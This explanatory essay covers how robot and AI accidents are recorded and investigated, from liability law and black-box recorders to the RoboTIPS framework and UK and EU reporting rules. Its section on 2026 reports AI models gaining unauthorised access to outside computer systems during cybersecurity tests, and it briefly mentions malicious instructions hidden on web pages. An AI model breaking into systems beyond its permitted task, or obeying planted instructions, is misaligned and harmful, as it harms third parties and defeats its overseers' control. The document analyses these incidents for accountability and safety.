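The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, helps the family more. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent.

1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
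2. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer can still try to prove otherwise.

The new directive, like the 1985 directive it replaces, doesn't let a manufacturer escape liability to injured people through its terms of use. The new directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so a child's distress over a robot dog could support a claim if it amounted to a recognised condition.

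The disclosure rule does not help an injured person if the company recorded nothing. The directive partly addresses this problem. Its recitals state that a court should presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires. A court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. But the presumption about missing logs applies only where some other law requires them, which makes the gaps for home robots and toys more serious. The robot may also have overwritten the relevant data before the injured person makes a claim.

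None of these EU rules protects a family in Bristol, where the team staged its first accident, because Great Britain is outside the EU.

### Could market pressure do the job instead?

The alternative to a legal requirement is to rely on people who have their own reasons to want the data. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) describes proposals by Gregory Falco, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, and an international group. They wanted recorders in all kinds of autonomous systems, including robot lawnmowers, but did not call for government mandates. They expected insurers, courts and customers to push for recorders, since insurers want to understand risks before offering cover, courts need evidence to decide who is liable, and customers want to avoid danger. Jirotka and Winfield were among the co-authors, although Winfield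 had argued two years earlier that recorders should be compulsory.

American cars are good evidence for this view. In 2019 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration dropped a plan to make event data recorders compulsory, because manufacturers already fitted them to nearly all new cars and light trucks. But cars had advantages that robots lack. The airbag computer already handled much of the data, so recording it added little cost. Federal rules also helped by setting out what a recorder had to store if a manufacturer chose to fit one.

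Insurers could have similar influence over a warehouse that uses hundreds of exoskeletons, since they can refuse cover or charge more if the suits keep no records. They have much less influence over a family buying one care robot. The family may not know whether the robot has a recorder, and is unlikely to choose one for the quality of its logs. Market pressure is therefore weakest for home robots, where EU law also has its largest gaps.

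Falco's group relied on the market for some things, but Stanford HAI reports that they thought companies should be required to publish their recorder data and information from interviews after an accident, so that independent analysts could study them and other manufacturers could learn from them. This goes further than any of the EU rules described here. Publishing the data would also be hard to accept when a robot has recorded an older woman in her own home. A better way to share the lessons would be to have an investigator examine the data in confidence and publish only the findings.

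## Who should investigate when a robot or AI system causes harm?

For most robots, no body exists to investigate the harm they cause. In British aviation, the Civil Aviation Authority sets and enforces safety rules, while a separate body, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, works out why aircraft crash. Winfield and Jirotka suggested in 2018 that driverless cars should have equivalents of both. Keeping the two separate helps because an investigator may find that the regulator contributed to a crash.

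If nobody else can do the job, the manufacturer will probably investigate itself. Robohub's *Robust and transparent governance is key to building trust in driverless cars* describes a hypothetical crash in which the traffic police have to ask the manufacturer for help. A company team arrives quickly because the car automatically reported the accident within seconds. The police give the team full access to the scene, and several weeks later the company issues a press statement with its own explanation.

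Winfield and Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist at University College London, argued in the Guardian in April 2018 that self-driving car companies should not investigate their own crashes. Stilgoe had given some of the reasons that spring in his essay *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology. The essay describes the death of Joshua Brown in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla running the company's Autopilot software drove into a truck crossing the road. The highway patrol blamed the truck driver. The federal car safety regulator concluded that Brown was also at fault for not watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looked more closely at how Brown had used Autopilot and found that his hands were off the wheel for 37 of the 37.5 minutes it was on. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers share data so that they don't each have to learn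 the same lesson separately. Tesla eventually cooperated, but Stilgoe objected that the public should not have to rely on a company's goodwill.

### Branches, records and a team of five

Winfield and colleagues turned these ideas into a framework for social robots in 2020. They wanted existing British regulators to create branches to investigate robot accidents. The Care Quality Commission would have one for care settings, and the Health and Safety Executive would have one for workplaces and schools. The national body that investigates healthcare accidents would also investigate accidents involving surgical robots.

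The RoboTIPS team considered it even more urgent to record every robot accident and near miss, because existing figures are poor. A search of one US government database returned 43 robot accidents since 1984, but a different US agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. The team learned that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because the press reported it. By comparison, staff in the English National Health Service report over 2 million safety incidents a year.

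A branch inside a regulator is less independent than the separate body that Winfield and Jirotka had suggested for cars. The NTSB's final report on the 2018 Uber death listed poor oversight by Arizona's transport department among the contributing factors, a criticism that a branch inside that department might have found harder to make. English healthcare may be moving towards having an investigator inside the regulator. The UK Department for Transport notes in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) that the government plans to move the healthcare investigator into the Care Quality Commission, though as a discrete entity.

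The branches would also leave a gap, because a robot that a family buys for an ordinary home, with no care staff involved, might not come under any of these regulators. Winfield and colleagues accept that the family's only recourse would then be to contact the manufacturer, which is the problem they started with.

### The care robot, cause by cause

To find out why an accident happened, the team proposed why-because analysis, a method developed by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and colleagues.

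1. Investigators gather testimony, recorder data, physical evidence and details of the setting.
2. They establish the facts, ideally checking what witnesses say against physical evidence.
3. They list the events that led to the outcome, including things that should have happened but did not.
4. They draw a graph with the accident at the top and its causes below. For each cause, they ask whether the outcome would have happened without it.

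In the care-robot case, the graph has two accidents at the top. The first was Rose's fall from the chair, which the robot did not cause. The second accident was its failure to raise the alarm. The robot had four ways of learning that she needed help, and all of them failed:

- It might have heard her, but she was too weak to make herself heard more than two metres away. The robot was further off, probably because it had lost its connection to the home hub and didn't know where she was.
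- Its own sensors might have detected the fall, but disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them.
- Sensors around the flat might have detected it, but their data reached the robot through the hub.
- Her alarm bracelet might have alerted the robot, but she had forgotten to put it on, and its signal also went through the hub.

Even if the robot had heard her or detected the fall, it could not have called for help without the connection. The team therefore first recommended a backup link over the mobile phone network. Second, it recommended that the robot report a lost connection to a maintenance engineer, since telling Rose had achieved nothing.

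Neither the disinfectant nor Rose's failure to wear her bracelet was a necessary cause if the test is applied strictly, because the connection was down and the alarm would have failed anyway. The team doesn't discuss this result. They still recommended changing the cleaning and having the robot remind Rose about the bracelet, which makes sense because either factor could contribute to the next accident. A court would be more interested in this accident, and the retirement complex that ordered the disinfecting could argue that the disinfectant had made no difference.

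### Learning without blame

Winfield and colleagues describe learning as the core purpose of accident investigation. In aviation, investigators may use what they collect in a major inquiry only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. People are more willing to admit mistakes if the admission can't be used against them. But Winfield and Jirotka had promoted the ethical black box as a way to establish who was responsible. Allowing its data in court gives manufacturers a reason to record as little as possible, but if the data is reserved for safety, the victim's family may learn what happened without being able to hold anyone to account.

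The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* shows one way to manage this conflict. It provides for inspectors who investigate automated vehicle incidents to reduce the risk of harm, not to establish blame or liability. They can demand information, search premises with a warrant, and require the police to let them interview a witness first. Anyone who obstructs them, and any inspector who discloses evidence without authority, can face up to two years in prison. An inspector's report cannot express an opinion on blame, but it can include findings from which readers could infer it.

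The Department for Transport plans a "data-sharing firewall" between the inspectors and the officials who penalise companies. Those officials could not ask for the inspectors' evidence, but they could collect their own. Under the same arrangement for robots, safety investigators and a court could each obtain the log from the manufacturer, while the law protected what people told the investigators in interviews. The manufacturer would still have an incentive to record little, so the law would also need to set a minimum for what the robot records.

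The department also says that the inspectors will ensure accountability by shifting attention from individual culpability to "system level learning". This is weaker than accountability in the RoboTIPS sense, because nobody in particular has to answer for the failure. In the Uber case, the NTSB found that the safety operator had been looking at a phone, but also that Uber had managed safety poorly and that its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB made Uber's part in the death public but could not hold the company accountable for it. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Winfield and colleagues cite the term "moral crumple zones" for the risk that human operators will take the blame for failures they did not fully control.

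The British inspectors have yet to start work. The sections of the Act that cover them still have no start date in UK Parliament's official text, updated to 12 June 2026. In *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. But the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. A driverless taxi service could therefore open before Britain has an inspector to investigate its crashes.

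The inspectors will be able to investigate near misses, as the RoboTIPS team wanted, but only those involving a vehicle authorised under the Act. A test car like Uber's would probably fall outside their remit, and so would every care robot.

### The manufacturer's engineer

Winfield and colleagues propose a five-member team to investigate robot accidents. Three members would be independent: a lead investigator, an expert on how people interact with robots, and an expert on robot hardware and software. The other two would be a senior manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the robot's manufacturer. The team could add others, such as a child psychologist, if the case required it.

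Two of the five would therefore have an interest in the result. In Rose's case, the manufacturer's engineer would help decide whether the robot had been badly designed, and a manager from the retirement complex would help decide whether the complex's cleaning rules had damaged it. The investigators also interviewed the complex's manager, who could have been both a witness and an investigator.

The manufacturer has to be involved somehow, because it may be the only organisation that can read the data. A Tesla engineer who had been a crash investigator joined the NTSB's inquiry into Brown's death. Even with this help, investigators could tell from the data that the car had not detected the truck, but not why.

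The NTSB lets companies take part as "parties" that contribute facts and expertise, but it writes the analysis itself and can remove them. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from an inquiry into another fatal crash, in California, because the company had published information about the crash without its approval. The RoboTIPS framework has no such rule. A simple improvement would be for the engineer and the manager to serve only as advisers and for the three independent members to reach the conclusions.

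Companies can reasonably investigate some of their own failures. Winfield and colleagues point out that organisations such as airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands of investigations a year, mostly into minor incidents and near misses. These take days or weeks, and the safety staff who run them usually work separately from the managers responsible for operations. Stilgoe and Winfield's objection is much stronger for deaths and serious injuries, where the company has more to lose. The framework doesn't say which incidents companies should investigate themselves, but some division will be necessary because no national body could investigate every minor collision between a robot and a person.

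### Reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act leaves most of the investigation to the provider of a high-risk AI system. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it, but within 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which gives investigators some protection against losing evidence.

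The authority can make its own inquiries, but its job is to enforce the law, and the Act doesn't create a separate safety investigator. Article 73 covers only serious incidents, not near misses. An incident is serious only if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Rose recovered fully, so the manufacturer might decide that it had nothing to report. If her robot were a medical device, the manufacturer would report most incidents under medical device law instead. Article 73 will probably have little effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin.

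Article 55 already applies, but only to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. These providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures, so here too the company supplies the first account of what went wrong. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

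### Calls for an AI investigator

In a 2017 lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. He wanted independent experts to review plans for important systems before launch, monitor the systems in use and analyse failures afterwards. A single board could build expertise that would be hard to maintain in a small branch of every regulator. But if it also reviewed plans, it might later have to investigate a system it had accepted. The RoboTIPS team's 2018 proposal avoids this problem by separating the regulator from the investigator.

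In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan consider what investigators would need to see when the AI system involved acts for a user, for instance by browsing websites or making purchases. They argue that existing incident reports rely too heavily on public information, which leaves out sensitive evidence such as an agent's written reasoning. They group possible causes into three kinds: the system itself, such as its training data; its circumstances, such as a malicious instruction hidden on a web page; and errors in the agent's thinking, such as misunderstanding a request. They want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. These records would resemble an ethical black box for software, but would also cover how the company built the system, which a robot's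 recorder would not capture.

### The intrusions of 2026

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has since provided a real case. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

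In some ways the evidence was better than the RoboTIPS team could expect from a robot, because Anthropic had transcripts of what the models did, but searching them was difficult. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed relevant transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

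The case partly supports both sides. Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself, admitted that its first search was incomplete, and ran a second search that few outsiders would have the computing power to repeat. But it found the fourth incident only because it was preparing to show its records to someone else. It also used a Claude model to look for misconduct by other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

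Anthropic also decided how to explain the incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The why-because test supports naming both kinds of cause. Proper isolation of the test environment would have prevented the intrusions, and so would a model that stopped when it saw signs that the systems were real. Anthropic disclosed the models' faults when it could have protected its product by mentioning only the misconfiguration, but an outside investigator could check whether it had left out anything else.

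Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, whose other work for the company shows how much the terms of a review matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither, and that they expected different terms in future. In a later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Although neither was an incident investigation, they show that a reviewer that depends on a company's permission can be honest and still be unable to show the public why it reached its conclusions.

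The European Commission could be more forceful, because since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to general-purpose models and fine their providers. Before acting on the intrusions, it might have to settle whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the model in the January incident was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

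A Commission investigation would be independent of the companies, but unlike an aviation safety investigation, it would aim to decide whether they had broken the law. Their staff would therefore have good reason to consult lawyers before admitting a mistake. So far, the intrusions have led to a company's account of its own conduct and plans for a review by METR, but no inquiry like the NTSB's.

### Does the aviation model fit software?

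Airliners of the same type fly for decades, so a finding from one crash can protect passengers for years. AI companies replace their models much faster, and might release several in the 20 months or so that the NTSB took to publish its final report on the Uber death. A slow investigation could end with recommendations for a system that nobody uses any more.

That would matter less if the findings were about the company's practices. For example, a lesson about isolating tests from the internet also applies to later models. Software is also easier to correct than aircraft, because a company can send a fix to every copy within days. An investigator of AI incidents would probably need to publish urgent findings within weeks and the full report later.

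A chatbot leaves no wreckage, which is a more serious problem when nobody has kept a log. Investigators could find the damaged sensors on Rose's robot even if its recorder had failed. But if a chatbot's company keeps the logs and an exact copy of the model, investigators can rerun the software, which they could never do with a crashed aircraft. The law would have to require companies to preserve both as soon as they learn of an incident, even for models they have withdrawn.

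Trade secrets are the hardest of the three to deal with, though aircraft manufacturers have them too. Air accident investigators see confidential material and publish what the public needs to know. AI companies may have more to protect, since a description of how a model works could help a competitor build one. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's study were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate concern, but the company that caused an incident should not decide what to withhold. An investigator with legal powers could hear the company's objections and then decide what to publish. The British Act makes it a crime for inspectors to leak what they learn, but it leaves the rules on publishing their reports to later regulations.
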